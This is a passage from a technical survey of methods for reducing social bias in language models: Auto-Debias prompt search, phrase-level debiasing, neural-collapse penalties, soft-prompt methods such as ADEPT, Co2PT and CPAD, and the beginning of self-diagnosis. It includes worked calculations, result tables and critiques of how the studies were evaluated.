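This yields 500 prompts, 100 of each length. To find them, the program scores about two million sequences, a tiny fraction of the 3 × 10¹⁸ possible five-word sequences. However, the search drops a sequence that starts out neutral, even if its full five-word version would have been the most biased.

Few of the resulting prompts read like English. The one-word prompts include "became", "professional" and "political", and the longer ones include "professional domestic real" and "united former feature right and". Many also overlap, as with "professional", "professional domestic" and "professional domestic real". The 500 prompts therefore amount to far fewer than 500 independent tests of the model.

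The procedure can handle more than two groups, although Guo and colleagues tested it only on gender and race. For religion, the target words would come in threes, such as "Judaism", "Christianity" and "Islam", and the divergence would compare the three distributions with their average.

### The equalising loss

The search looks for prompts with a high divergence, and the fine-tuning then tries to make the divergence on those prompts as low as possible. Let aₖ and bₖ be the two words of the k-th target pair, and let p(x, a) be the model's distribution over attribute words when prompt x contains the word a. The loss for one prompt is

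loss(x) = Σₖ JSD(p(x, aₖ), p(x, bₖ)),

and the total loss is the average over all 500 prompts. The method compares "he" only with "she" and "father" only with "mother", so "he" and "father" may still lead to different completions.

Suppose that the only attribute words are "manager" and "receptionist". After "he" the model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and after "she" 0.3 and 0.7. The average m is 0.55 and 0.45. With natural logarithms,

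KL(he‖m) = 0.8 × log(0.8/0.55) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.45) = 0.300 − 0.162 = 0.138

KL(she‖m) = 0.3 × log(0.3/0.55) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.45) = −0.182 + 0.309 = 0.127

JSD = ½ × (0.138 + 0.127) ≈ 0.13 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms).

Training on this pair lowers the probability of "manager" after "he" and raises it after "she". The loss is zero whenever the two probabilities are equal, even if both are 0.8, which would extend the old male pattern to everyone. The value they reach depends on the network and the training procedure, and the calculation uses no employment figures or other standard of fairness.

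The example also assumes that the probabilities of the two words have been rescaled to sum to one, whereas a real model gives much of its probability to words outside the list. After rescaling, the loss can be zero even if the listed words have a total probability of 40% after "he" and 10% after "she", as long as each word's share of that total is the same in both cases.

The loss does not reward the model for preserving its language ability. A model could minimise it by giving every attribute word the same probability regardless of the input. The main protection against this is to train for only one epoch (a single pass through the training data) with a small learning rate.

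Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so afterwards the 500 prompts have served their purpose, and people use the debiased model with ordinary input.

Guo and colleagues compare Auto-Debias to adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that a model handles badly and train it to handle them better. Adversarial training usually alternates between these steps many times, but Auto-Debias searches only once, on the original model, so it would miss any other prompts on which "he" and "she" still produce different completions after fine-tuning.

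### Results on BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa

Guo and colleagues debiased each model five times and averaged the scores. The table shows the results for gender before and after debiasing. The ideal score is 0 for SEAT and 50 for CrowS-Pairs. CoLA, a GLUE task, tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, and higher scores are better.

| Model | SEAT, average of six tests | CrowS-Pairs, gender (%) | CoLA |
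|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.35 → 0.14 | 57.63 → 54.92 | 0.53 → 0.52 |
| ALBERT | 0.28 → 0.18 | 56.87 → 47.86 | 0.59 → 0.58 |
| RoBERTa | 0.67 → 0.20 | 54.96 → 49.77 | 0.52 → 0.46 |

The SEAT averages fell for all three models, most for RoBERTa, whose effect size on one of the two career and family tests dropped from 1.61 to 0.16. However, the effect size on one of RoBERTa's science tests rose from 0.31 to 0.42. Because the averages use absolute values, they cannot show whether a debiased model has become biased in the opposite direction.

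In 2022 these were the best published SEAT averages for the three models, but on BERT the lead was only 0.01 over FairFil, which corrects sentence vectors after the model has produced them and averaged 0.15. A difference that small means little between scores from separate laboratories. Guo and colleagues copied the scores for FairFil and two other rivals from the papers that introduced them, and computed those for counterfactual data augmentation (0.25) and dropout (0.42) from released models. The comparison with Context-Debias is also uneven, because its average of 0.53 covers only the three of the six tests that its paper reported. On those three, the original BERT averages 0.38 and Auto-Debias 0.13, so Auto-Debias is still well ahead.

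On CrowS-Pairs, ALBERT overcorrected. Debiasing lowered the share of pairs in which it preferred the more stereotyped sentence from 56.87% to 47.86%, slightly below the balanced 50%. With only 262 pairs about gender, a perfectly balanced model could score this low by chance. But on the pairs that illustrate a stereotype rather than contradict one, the share fell further, from 54.72% to 43.58%. BERT improved by only 2.7 points, or about seven sentence pairs.

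Racial bias was harder to reduce. BERT's average over five racial SEAT tests fell only from 0.23 to 0.18, and on one of them the effect size moved further from zero, from −0.10 to 0.25. ALBERT improved on all five, and its average fell from 0.46 to 0.17. Guo and colleagues left RoBERTa out because its average was already 0.05, and they compared no other debiasing methods on race.

Most GLUE scores hardly changed. Guo and colleagues discuss one exception, CoLA, where RoBERTa fell from 0.52 to 0.46. They suggest that changing the distribution of words through prompts may have damaged the model's knowledge of grammar. That seems plausible, since the model was trained on ungrammatical strings like "she united former feature right and [MASK]". The loss persisted even though the model is fine-tuned again for GLUE before it is tested. They do not discuss ALBERT's drop from 0.55 to 0.47 on another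 GLUE task, WNLI.

### How far the results support the claim

The ungrammatical prompts can still be useful, since they may activate the same associations as ordinary sentences and a person would never have thought of them. But a constraint that holds on "he professional domestic real [MASK]" may not hold on the sentences people write. CrowS-Pairs is a better test than SEAT of whether the effect carries over, because crowdworkers wrote its sentences without reference to Auto-Debias.

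SEAT is closer than CrowS-Pairs to what Auto-Debias is trained to do. SEAT is computed from internal vectors and the training loss from completions, but both measure links between gendered and stereotyped words, so a method trained to break those links should do well on SEAT. On BERT, Auto-Debias removed more than half of the bias measured by SEAT and about a third of the excess over 50% on CrowS-Pairs.

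Guo and colleagues suggest that their approach may be more objective than earlier ones because nobody has to write the prompts. But people still had to compile the lists of target and attribute words, which limit what the search can find. If "engineer" is missing from the attribute list, a prompt does not score higher for making the model strongly associate engineers with men. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that existing lists are short and that there are none for education, literacy or income, or for combinations of groups. They propose having the model generate lists by completing "the man has a job as" and "the woman has a job as". This would reveal many of the model's own stereotypes, but someone would still have to decide which words belong on the list.

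With more training steps, prompts and target words, Guo and colleagues could bring the SEAT score very close to zero, but the model became worse at language. The SEAT score after debiasing therefore depends partly on when the developer stopped training. Two methods' SEAT averages are comparable only if both methods leave the model about equally capable, which the averages don't measure.

### From single words to phrases

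Auto-Debias fills one blank with one word, so it cannot handle stereotypes named by two-word phrases, such as "mathematical theory" or "dance art". *General Phrase Debiaser* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to phrases.

They began by collecting phrases automatically. A program took the text of hyperlinks on Wikipedia pages, put each phrase into the 14 sentence templates that SEAT uses, and averaged the resulting vectors. It then kept the phrases whose vectors were most similar to those of hand-picked words about mathematics, art and science. Phrases about careers came from an existing list. This gave 624 phrases for the search.

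For a two-word phrase, the prompt ends in two blanks. The model scores each word at its own position, and the program adds the two scores and applies the softmax across all phrases of that length. Suppose "mathematical" scores 3 in the first blank and "theory" scores 2 in the second, while "dance" and "art" score 2 and 1. The totals are 5 and 3, and if these were the only phrases, "mathematical theory" would have a probability of e⁵/(e⁵ + e³), or 0.88. The rest follows Auto-Debias, which searches for prompts with up to five connecting words, keeps 100 prompts at each length, and then fine-tunes the model to reduce the divergence. One weakness is that the model scores each word while the other is hidden, so "mathematical art" would get a high score if both its words did, whether or not the phrase makes sense.

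BERT's average on the gender SEAT tests fell from 0.35 to 0.12. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, improved from 0.79 to 0.52 but remained more biased than the original BERT. GLUE scores stayed about the same apart from small losses, such as BERT's fall from 0.59 to 0.56 on CoLA.

The evaluation resembles the training even more closely here than it does for Auto-Debias. Shi and colleagues chose careers, mathematics, art and science as their topics, all of which SEAT tests, and selected phrases with SEAT's own templates. SEAT was also their only measure of bias. The score of 0.12 is therefore evidence that the method can remove the associations it targets, but not that using phrases makes a model fairer in other respects.

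Their table also gives a different result for Auto-Debias on BERT, 0.20 instead of 0.14. The 0.06 difference is several times larger than the lead Auto-Debias had over FairFil, and at 0.20 Auto-Debias would have ranked behind FairFil.

The two papers also disagree about which words Auto-Debias's equalising loss covers. Shi and colleagues write that Auto-Debias debiases the model's entire vocabulary, and they present adjusting only stereotyped phrases as an advantage of their own method. Guo and colleagues' text restricts the loss to a list of stereotyped words, but their formula for the KL term sums over the whole vocabulary, which may explain the confusion. The difference matters because a loss over the whole vocabulary would also penalise a model for expecting "waitress" more after "she" than after "he".

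### A common trace in debiased models

Other researchers have asked whether debiased models share an internal property, however they were debiased. If so, it might be possible to train for that property directly, without searching for prompts. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness*, looked for it in a phenomenon called neural collapse.

Neural collapse occurs in networks that have trained for a long time to sort inputs into classes. The internal vectors of inputs from one class bunch together, and their mean lines up with the weights that the last layer uses to recognise that class. A language model can be seen as a classifier with one class for each word in its vocabulary. For a word c, let μ(c) be the mean of the model's internal vectors at all the places in a text where c is the right answer, and let w(c) be the word's embedding, with which the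 model compares its internal vector in order to score c. Xu and colleagues measured

U = standard deviation, across words c, of cos(w(c), μ(c) − μ̄),

where μ̄ is the average of all the means. A low U indicates that the words are all aligned with their embeddings to a similar degree. It does not require the alignment to be good, since a model in which every word was equally badly aligned would also have a U of zero.

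One study used 425 gendered words to compare BERT with three debiased versions of it. MABEL, which trains on sentence pairs with the genders swapped, had a U (a measure of neural collapse) of 0.070, against 0.096 for the original BERT on the same text. BEC, which fine-tunes on gender-swapped text, had a U of 0.056, against 0.062 for the original. ASE, which adds fairness penalties while the model learns a particular task, also had 0.056, against 0.063. The other standard measures of neural collapse showed no consistent pattern.

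Xu and colleagues report that the differences are much smaller for the vocabulary as a whole, which would tie the effect to gender. This is true of BEC, and MABEL's U rose. But for ASE, U fell by 0.013 over the whole vocabulary and by only 0.007 for gendered words, so the greater alignment in that model looks like a general effect of fine-tuning.

The researchers then added U to each method's training loss as a penalty. On StereoSet's gender items, stereotype scores fell from 56.92 to 55.38 for MABEL, from 57.33 to 56.36 for ASE, and from 58.30 to 57.89 for BEC. The effect was larger on WinoBias, which tests whether a model can tell which of two people, described by their occupations, a pronoun refers to. Models do better when the right answer fits a stereotype. For MABEL, this advantage shrank from 23.7 points to 16.9 on one of the test's two sentence types. GLUE scores changed little overall,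 although MABEL lost 3.6 points on one task.

Xu and colleagues tested the penalty without another debiasing method by training BERT to fill in hidden pronouns, both with the penalty and without it. The penalty lowered the stereotype score from 58.65 to 57.23 and raised the ICAT from 60.24 to 64.53. The original BERT has a worse stereotype score (60.28) but a better ICAT (66.86). So the penalty reduced bias on its own, but the pronoun training weakened the model's language ability.

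Like Context-Debias, this penalty uses internal representations and alters the model's weights. Xu and colleagues did not test Auto-Debias, and nobody knows whether equalising a model's completions produces the same alignment. Their comparison includes FairFil, which came very close to Auto-Debias on SEAT. FairFil's stereotype score on StereoSet is a nearly perfect 50.93, but its language modelling score is 44.85, about as bad as random choice. Evidently, a method can score well on SEAT even if the model can no longer fill in a blank reliably.

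### What later fine-tuning undoes

Developers usually fine-tuned BERT for a task, such as sorting reviews or detecting toxic comments, which changes the weights again. *Causal-Debias* (Zhou, Mao and colleagues, 2023), co-written by Yi Yang, one of the three researchers behind Auto-Debias, tested how this affects the debiasing. The researchers took a BERT model debiased with Auto-Debias and fine-tuned it to classify the sentiment of short texts. Before fine-tuning, words such as "career", "family", "science" and "dance" lay at more similar distances from "man" and "woman" than in the original model. Afterwards, this improvement had almost disappeared.

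The evidence for this is a set of plots that project vectors with hundreds of dimensions into two. Such plots distort distances, so they can illustrate the problem but not measure its size. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Auto-Debias may have hidden the bias without removing it, or that the model may have relearned stereotypes from the new training text. Their own method debiases the model during task training. It adds copies of the training sentences with the gendered words swapped, along with similar sentences from other sources, and trains the model to rely only on patterns that hold in all versions.

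Liu, Afshari and colleagues (2024) measured the effect with StereoSet in *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness*. They debiased BERT with counterfactual data augmentation, not Auto-Debias, and then fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 examples from three datasets: one of toxic comments and two about whether one sentence follows from another. They varied the number of examples and the share that mentioned women. In most cases the debiased model was more biased after fine-tuning than before, and more examples brought back more bias. But its stereotype score never rose much above 55, while models fine-tuned without debiasing scored close to the original BERT.

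Liu and colleagues conclude that the debiased model's score is roughly the lowest one can expect after fine-tuning on typical, somewhat biased data. This result is less discouraging than the plots in *Causal-Debias*, since part of the benefit survived. The two studies used different debiasing methods and measures, so it is unclear from them how much of Auto-Debias's effect would remain after fine-tuning.

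### Auto-Debias on larger models

The original experiments used models with a few hundred million weights at most. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied Auto-Debias to two of Meta's Llama models from 2024, with 8 billion and 3 billion weights. These models are autoregressive, but they can still fill the blank in an Auto-Debias prompt because it always comes last. The table shows their scores before and after debiasing. The ideal StereoSet score is 50. The WinoBias gap is the difference between how often the model chooses the stereotypical and the anti-stereotypical pronoun, so the ideal is zero.

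| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, gender | 77.34 → 79.69 | 82.40 → 80.00 |
| StereoSet, nationality | 68.43 → 69.07 | 66.31 → 65.59 |
| StereoSet, profession | 76.96 → 77.33 | 70.89 → 70.38 |
| StereoSet, religion | 56.94 → 70.08 | 57.89 → 59.21 |
| BBQ accuracy, ambiguous questions | 54.50 → 54.61 | 58.95 → 58.53 |
| BBQ accuracy, disambiguated questions | 91.18 → 91.06 | 84.61 → 84.62 |
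| WinoBias gap | 25.26 → 22.98 | 91.42 → 92.92 |

Auto-Debias made almost no difference except on religion for the 8-billion-parameter model, where the result was much worse. That result comes from only about 80 test items.

Fine-tuning may have equalised the completions of the training prompts without affecting the tests, or it may hardly have changed the model at all. The first explanation would count heavily against the idea that constraining prompt outputs makes the whole model fairer, but the BBQ scores favour the second, as none of them moved by more than half a point. Settings that suited BERT could well be too weak for a model with about 70 times as many weights, and the divergence on the training prompts after fine-tuning would show whether they were. Lin and colleagues also had less reason than Auto-Debias's inventors to find its best settings, because they ran it as a baseline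 for their own method, which holds selected neurons at a fixed value. The bias could be reduced, since their method lowered the larger model's gender score on StereoSet from 77.34 to 68.75.

Lin and colleagues consider fine-tuning methods of this kind increasingly impractical for large language models because they require so much time and computing power. Guo and colleagues debiased BERT on a single graphics card, but with a model of many billions of weights, even trying a few learning rates takes a lot of computation, and the whole procedure would have to be repeated for each new version of the model.

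## Learned prompts with the model's weights frozen

Researchers can freeze a model's weights and train only a soft prompt, a small set of vectors fed to the model along with the text. They have used soft prompts to constrain hidden states, completions and decisions, mostly in models about the size of BERT.

### How prompt tuning works

A language model first converts each token of its input into a vector, or embedding, by looking it up in a table. A written prompt can only use vectors already in that table. Prompt tuning, described in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021), removes this restriction by placing a few extra vectors, which training can set to any values, in front of the embedded text. If X holds the embeddings of the text and P holds the prompt vectors, the model receives [P; X] and processes both in the same way. Later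 layers combine information from different positions, so the prompt can affect how the model handles every word.

Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the model on an example with the prompt in front and compute the loss.
2. Work backwards from the loss to the input, using the chain rule to find how a small change in each prompt value would change the loss.
3. Adjust the prompt to lower the loss, and leave the weights as they are.

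In step 2, the frozen weights determine what effect the prompt has. Suppose a toy network's output is 2 × (x + p), where the weight 2 is frozen, the input x is 1 and the prompt p starts at 0. The output is then 2. If the target is 5, the squared error is 9, and its derivative with respect to p is 2 × (2 − 5) × 2 = −12, so raising p reduces the error. With a step size of 0.1, p becomes 1.2 and the output rises to 4.4. The weight is still 2, and deleting p restores the original output.

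Because the model's weights are frozen, removing the prompt restores the original model exactly. A developer can also store one copy of the model with a separate prompt for each task. For Google's T5 model with 11 billion weights, a prompt of five vectors contains only 20,480 numbers.

Prefix tuning, a related method, inserts trained vectors at every layer, which gives training more direct control over the network. Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, compared this with inserting vectors only at the input, using Wikipedia text plus copies with the gendered words swapped. With 16 vectors at the input, BERT's gender score on StereoSet fell from 60.28 to 58.07, but its score on CrowS-Pairs stayed at about 57. With 16 vectors in every layer, the scores were 57.82 on StereoSet and 53.59 on CrowS-Pairs.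 On GPT-2, an autoregressive model of similar size, the placement of the vectors made almost no difference.

Fatemi, Xing and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to reduce bias this way in *Improving Gender Fairness of Pre-Trained Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*. They froze RoBERTa and trained new embeddings for the names of professions, again on text with the genders swapped. These embeddings replaced the original ones for words like "nurse" instead of being added before the text. Accuracy on Winogender, which tests whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to, rose from 50.9% to 64.5%. Training all the weights on the same text gave 57.3%. The average GLUE score fell from 86.5 to 83.3 with the weights frozen and to 80.2 with all the weights trained. Freezing the weights limited the drop but did not prevent it, since the model had lost its original embeddings for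 the professions.

### ADEPT: matching distances inside the network

Yang and colleagues train ADEPT's soft prompt as follows:

1. Choose pairs of target words, such as "uncle" and "aunt", and a list of neutral words, such as "science" and "ambitious". Collect sentences that contain them. For gender, Yang and colleagues took 44,683 news sentences for each sex and 20,710 for the neutral words.
2. Run the sentences through the model with the prompt and extract the hidden states of the listed words. Average those of the male words into a male prototype, e(male), and do the same for the female words.
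3. Convert the distances between each prototype and the neutral words into a probability distribution. For a neutral word n with hidden state e(n),

   p(n | male) = exp(−‖e(male) − e(n)‖² / 2ρ²) / Σ exp(−‖e(male) − e(n′)‖² / 2ρ²),

   where the sum runs over all neutral words and ρ, set to 15, controls how quickly the probability falls with distance.
4. Compute the bias loss, which is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the male and female distributions.
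5. Compute the representation loss, a KL divergence that measures how far the hidden states have moved from those of the original model.
6. Adjust the prompt to reduce the total loss, and repeat from step 2:

   L = L(bias) + λ L(representation), with λ = 7/3.

Suppose that "science" and "dance" are the only neutral words, and that the male prototype lies at a distance of 10 from "science" and 20 from "dance". The two exponentials are exp(−100/450) = 0.80 and exp(−400/450) = 0.41, which gives probabilities of 0.66 and 0.34. If the distances are reversed for the female prototype, so are the probabilities, and the divergence is about 0.05. The divergence would be zero if the two prototypes had the same distances, or if the female prototype were farther from both words and each squared distance grew by the same amount. This is because the loss depends only on the differences between each prototype's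 squared distances.

The representation loss prevents the prompt from destroying information to remove bias. A λ of 7/3 gives preservation 70% of the total weight and bias reduction 30%.

The constraint applies to the hidden states of the listed words, but a completion depends on the hidden state at the blank. The model could therefore complete "he has a job as [MASK]" and "she has a job as [MASK]" differently even if the male and female distributions matched perfectly.

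### How well ADEPT worked

Yang and colleagues tested ADEPT on BERT-large, which has 335 million weights. The prompt had 40 tokens and 1.97 million trainable numbers, or 0.6% of the model's size. Forty vectors at the input alone would contain about 41,000 numbers, so the prompt evidently enters every layer. They compared ADEPT with Context-Debias and with a version of BERT fine-tuned on ADEPT's loss. The ideal score is 0 for SEAT and 50 for CrowS-Pairs. The last four rows are GLUE tasks, where higher is better.

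| Test | Original | Context-Debias | Fine-tuned on ADEPT's loss | ADEPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT, career and family | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| SEAT, mathematics and arts | 0.42 | −0.81 | −0.27 | −0.57 |
| SEAT, science and arts | −0.26 | −0.94 | −0.14 | 0.13 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender (%) | 55.73 | 47.71 | 52.29 | 48.85 |
| SST-2 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 93.6 | 93.3 |
| MRPC | 83.1 | 70.3 | 83.6 | 84.6 |
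| RTE | 69.3 | 61.0 | 69.0 | 69.7 |
| WNLI | 53.5 | 45.1 | 46.5 | 47.9 |

The prompt clearly did better than Context-Debias, which made all three SEAT scores worse and lowered the model's MRPC score by 12.8 points. Yang and colleagues ran Context-Debias with the settings from its original paper, so better settings might have narrowed the gap.

The prompt's advantage over fine-tuning on the same loss is doubtful. The average absolute SEAT score is 0.25 for the fine-tuned model, 0.27 for the prompt and 0.35 for the original model, although Yang and colleagues write that fine-tuning fails to beat the prompt despite having far more trainable parameters. The prompt overcorrected on mathematics and arts, leaving a reversed association stronger than the original one. It was closer to balance than the fine-tuned model on CrowS-Pairs, but only by about three sentence pairs. The results do support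 the claim that the prompt reduced bias by a similar amount with 0.6% as many trainable parameters.

The scores also come from two different prompts. Yang and colleagues trained the prompt for ten epochs for SEAT and GLUE, but for only 500 steps for CrowS-Pairs, because BERT's output layer still needs hidden states like those of the original model. The table therefore doesn't show whether the model can still fill in blanks with the longer-trained prompt, which produced the better-known SEAT scores.

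For the GLUE tests, Yang and colleagues unfroze BERT's weights and fine-tuned the model on each task with the debiasing prompt in place. In a second version, they also continued training the prompt. They did not measure bias again afterwards, so it is unclear whether a prompt prevents bias from returning during fine-tuning.

### A prompt trained on completions

In *Prompting Fairness*, Chisca, Rad and Lemnaru (2024) trained a soft prompt on an outcome constraint. The prompt is three vectors that anyone with the model can put in front of any input. The training data are 159 templates, mostly about occupations, such as "[he/she] works as a [MASK]".

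For each template, the loss compares the model's probabilities with a fixed reference, the average of the original model's predictions for men and women. If the original gave "teacher" a probability of 0.2 after "he" and 0.4 after "she", the reference is 0.3 for both. Gendered words are averaged with their counterparts, each after the matching pronoun. If "waiter" had 0.1 after "he" and "waitress" 0.3 after "she", the reference is 0.2 for "waiter" after "he" and 0.2 for "waitress" after "she". The loss is the KL divergence from this reference, summed over templates and genders.

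This design avoids two weaknesses of the Auto-Debias loss. The completions must match at a specific value, so the prompt cannot satisfy the constraint by extending the male pattern to everyone. The distribution also includes the total probability of all unlisted words, so the listed words cannot become much more likely overall for one gender. But the reference comes from a biased model, and Chisca and colleagues warn that very unfair predictions for one group would skew the average.

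Without the rule for gendered words, the StereoSet gender score was better (57.60 instead of 58.46), but the model's top completion for "he was an efficient [MASK]" was "woman". Chisca and colleagues argue that a model that no longer distinguishes men from women may count as unbiased but would be unsuitable for many uses.

Results depended heavily on the starting values of the three vectors. The table shows averages over at least five training runs. Its SEAT scores are not comparable with those that Guo and colleagues reported, since BERT before debiasing scores 0.62 here and 0.35 in their results.

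| Model and starting values | SEAT, average of six tests | StereoSet, gender | Language modelling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no prompt | 0.62 | 60.28 | 84.17 |
| BERT, random | 0.39 | 58.90 | 84.04 |
| BERT, female words | 0.33 | 58.46 | 84.46 |
| RoBERTa, no prompt | 0.94 | 66.32 | 88.93 |
| RoBERTa, random | 0.84 | 65.50 | 88.73 |
| RoBERTa, neutral words | 0.64 | 63.94 | 88.91 |

The best starting words differed between models, and Chisca and colleagues identified them on the same tests they report, so the best results are somewhat optimistic. On StereoSet, even these prompts removed less than a fifth of BERT's excess over the ideal stereotype score of 50. Projection reduced bias more, with a SEAT average of 0.20 and a gender score of 57.25 for BERT, but it lowered the language modelling score to 80.63. The prompts' main strength is that they hardly affect the model's language ability.

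### Prompts trained for a particular task

A general debiasing prompt may stop working once developers adapt the model to a task. *Co2PT* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) therefore trains the prompt on the task and the fairness constraint together. It keeps BERT frozen and trains 20 prompt vectors in every layer.

For each training sentence that mentions a gender, Co2PT creates a twin with the gender swapped. Let h be the model's vector for a sentence and h′ the vector for its twin. The fairness loss is

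−log [exp(sim(h, h′)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(h, h′ⱼ)/τ)],

where sim is the cosine similarity, τ is 0.05, and the sum runs over the twins of all sentences in the batch. Minimising it pulls "The man is playing the piano" towards "The woman is playing the piano" and away from unrelated sentences. The constraint is on internal vectors, as in ADEPT, but Dong and colleagues evaluate the model on its decisions.

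In one test of Co2PT, a model rates how similar "A man is walking" is to "A nurse is walking", then does the same with "woman" in place of "man". The average difference between the two ratings was 0.282 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.321 for ordinary prompt tuning, so freezing the weights does not make a model fairer by itself. Co2PT reduced the difference to 0.058, with almost no loss of accuracy on the underlying task. For a BERT model debiased with Auto-Debias and then fine-tuned, the difference was 0.312, and adding Co2PT reduced it to 0.068.

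Some of this improvement has little to do with gender swapping. When Dong and colleagues replaced each twin with a second copy of the same sentence, processed with different connections randomly switched off, the difference still fell to 0.161, about 60% of the full reduction. Adding the swapped sentences to the training data without the loss above gave a difference of 0.291.

The gains were smaller when the model predicted people's occupations from their biographies. The gap between men and women in the rate of correct predictions was 2.54 percentage points, down from 3.17 with ordinary prompt tuning. A measure that gives each occupation equal weight improved only from 0.129 to 0.123, and ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better at 0.119.

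Dai, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigate Extrinsic Social Bias in Pre-trained Language Models via Continuous Prompts Adjustment*, wanted to avoid hand-written word lists. Their method, CPAD, needs training texts labelled with the author's group instead. It has three phases:

1. Fine-tune the whole model on the task, together with a task prompt.
2. Freeze the model. For each group, average the scores that the model gives to every word in its vocabulary at a blank after the text. This average is the group's "continuous token list". Then train a debiasing prompt that moves the scores for each text away from the author's group average and towards the other group's.
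3. Mix the two prompts, usually in equal parts, and use the result at run time.

Phase 2 training aims to make one group's texts look like the other's, so using the debiasing prompt alone would overcorrect. Any fairness comes from the mixing, and the developer has to find a suitable ratio by experiment. Because phase 1 changes the weights, removing the debiasing prompt restores the fine-tuned model, not the original.

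Dai and colleagues tested CPAD on ALBERT-xxlarge, comparing it with the same model and task prompt before debiasing. They added the gap between groups in true positive rate, which is the gap used to assess equal opportunity, to the gap in true negative rate.

| Task and groups | Sum of gaps (percentage points) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, race | 13.29 → 10.23 | 87.62 → 86.29 |
| Sentiment, African American or white-aligned English | 56.03 → 41.29 | 79.82 → 72.60 |
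| Numeracy, race and age | 35.69 → 22.45 | 70.69 → 70.87 |

On sentiment, debiasing narrowed the gaps but lowered accuracy by seven points, and the gaps remained very large. These figures come from the best of four templates for building the token lists. With another template, the sum of the gaps on sentiment was 57.86, slightly worse than without debiasing.

The four methods share the name of prompt tuning but constrain and change different things:

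| Method | What the fairness loss constrains | What training changes | Main weights in later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADEPT | Distances between hidden states | Prompt vectors | Frozen in the bias tests, fine-tuned for GLUE |
| Chisca and colleagues | Probabilities of words in a blank | Three vectors at the input | Frozen |
| Co2PT | Similarity of sentence vectors | Vectors in every layer, for one task | Frozen |
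| CPAD | Scores for the whole vocabulary at a blank | The whole model, then debiasing prompts | Fine-tuned for the task, then frozen |

### Access, interpretation and coverage

Training a soft prompt requires gradients, which means having access to the model's weights. Running it requires a way to feed in vectors that don't correspond to any text. Both are possible for a company with its own model and for anyone with an open one, but not for customers of a service that accepts only text. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to methods that train few parameters, points out that the extra vectors also add computation to every run.

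Unlike a written instruction, a soft prompt is also hard to check by reading it, so a reviewer has to test it to learn what it does. Lester and colleagues found that the vocabulary words closest to each trained vector formed sensible clusters, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but the prompts as a whole had no readable meaning. Chisca and colleagues found that some of their vectors had moved close to female words, so the prompt may work partly by offsetting a male default. Soft prompts can even be trained to increase bias. *Prompt Tuning Pushes Farther, Contrastive Learning Pulls Closer* (2023) trains one to exaggerate the difference between gender-swapped sentences, then fine-tunes the model on the resulting harder examples.

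Most of this work treats gender as binary. ADEPT, Co2PT and the three-vector prompt rely on pairs like "he" and "she", though Yang and colleagues also trained a version of ADEPT for three religions. CPAD covers race and age but allows only two groups for each. Xie and Lukasiewicz found that their methods worked less well on race and religion than on gender, and suspect that word swapping is the cause.

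### Larger generative models

Soft prompts may work better on larger models. Lester and colleagues found that prompt tuning lagged behind fine-tuning on small versions of T5 but matched it at 11 billion weights, where the length and starting values of the prompt hardly mattered. BERT and RoBERTa are far smaller than that.

The most direct test on larger models was discouraging. In *PRIDE*, Menke and Hagendorff (2025) trained ten-vector prompts for three models with seven or eight billion weights, using news articles about LGBTQ people. They compared the prompts with LoRA, which counts as weight-based debiasing because it adds small trained matrices to the frozen original weights. Their test, WinoQueer, scores models from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral and higher scores indicate bias against queer people. The table shows the averages for gender identity.

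| Model | Original | Soft prompt | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.83 | 72.96 | 58.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.78 | 82.03 | 44.11 |
| Gemma 7B | 74.86 | 75.87 | 21.07 |

The soft prompts produced no statistically significant change. LoRA had a large effect, but it overcorrected Gemma so much that it ended farther from 50 than it began.

The training method is a more likely explanation for the result than model size. Menke and Hagendorff suggest that prompt tuning works only in models with more than a billion parameters, but all three of their models are well above that. They started the prompts from random values, did not tune the settings, and trained the prompts only to predict the news text, with no fairness term in the loss. The result is stronger evidence against this training method than against soft prompts in general.

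Other recent studies of generative models have used learned vectors differently or not at all. Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *BiasGym*, freeze a chat model and train one new token to represent an imaginary country whose people are stereotyped, for example as always late. They use the token to find the parts of the network that carry the stereotype, then switch those parts off or steer the model's internal activity away from the stereotype. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) compares its method with eleven others on models of up to 70 billion weights. It sorts them into written prompts, training that changes the weights, and corrections at run time, with no category for learned prompts. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) imposes a constraint on matched prompts by equalising the expected rewards for the two versions during reinforcement learning, but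 this changes the weights.

Cherepanova and colleagues trained soft prompts for demographic parity on tabular data. None of these studies uses a fairness loss like that of ADEPT or Chisca and colleagues to reduce stereotypes in text generated by a frozen model with billions of weights. It therefore remains unclear whether the modest gains from those losses on BERT would grow or disappear in larger models.

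## Lowering the probability of words that a biased prompt favours

Schick, Udupa and Schütze introduced self-debiasing in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (2021). Unlike a soft prompt, it needs no training, only the model's next-word probabilities and a short description of the unwanted text, such as "a threat". The method prompts the model to produce such text, finds the words that become more likely as a result, and makes those words less likely in the real output. It can work only if the model connects the description with the right words, so Schick and colleagues tested that first.

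### Self-diagnosis

In self-diagnosis, a model judges a text that it or another model has written. The input contains the text in quotation marks, followed by "Question: Does the above text contain a threat?" and "Answer:". The score compares the probabilities of two possible next words:

p(threat | text) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.06 and "No" 0.02, the score is 0.75.

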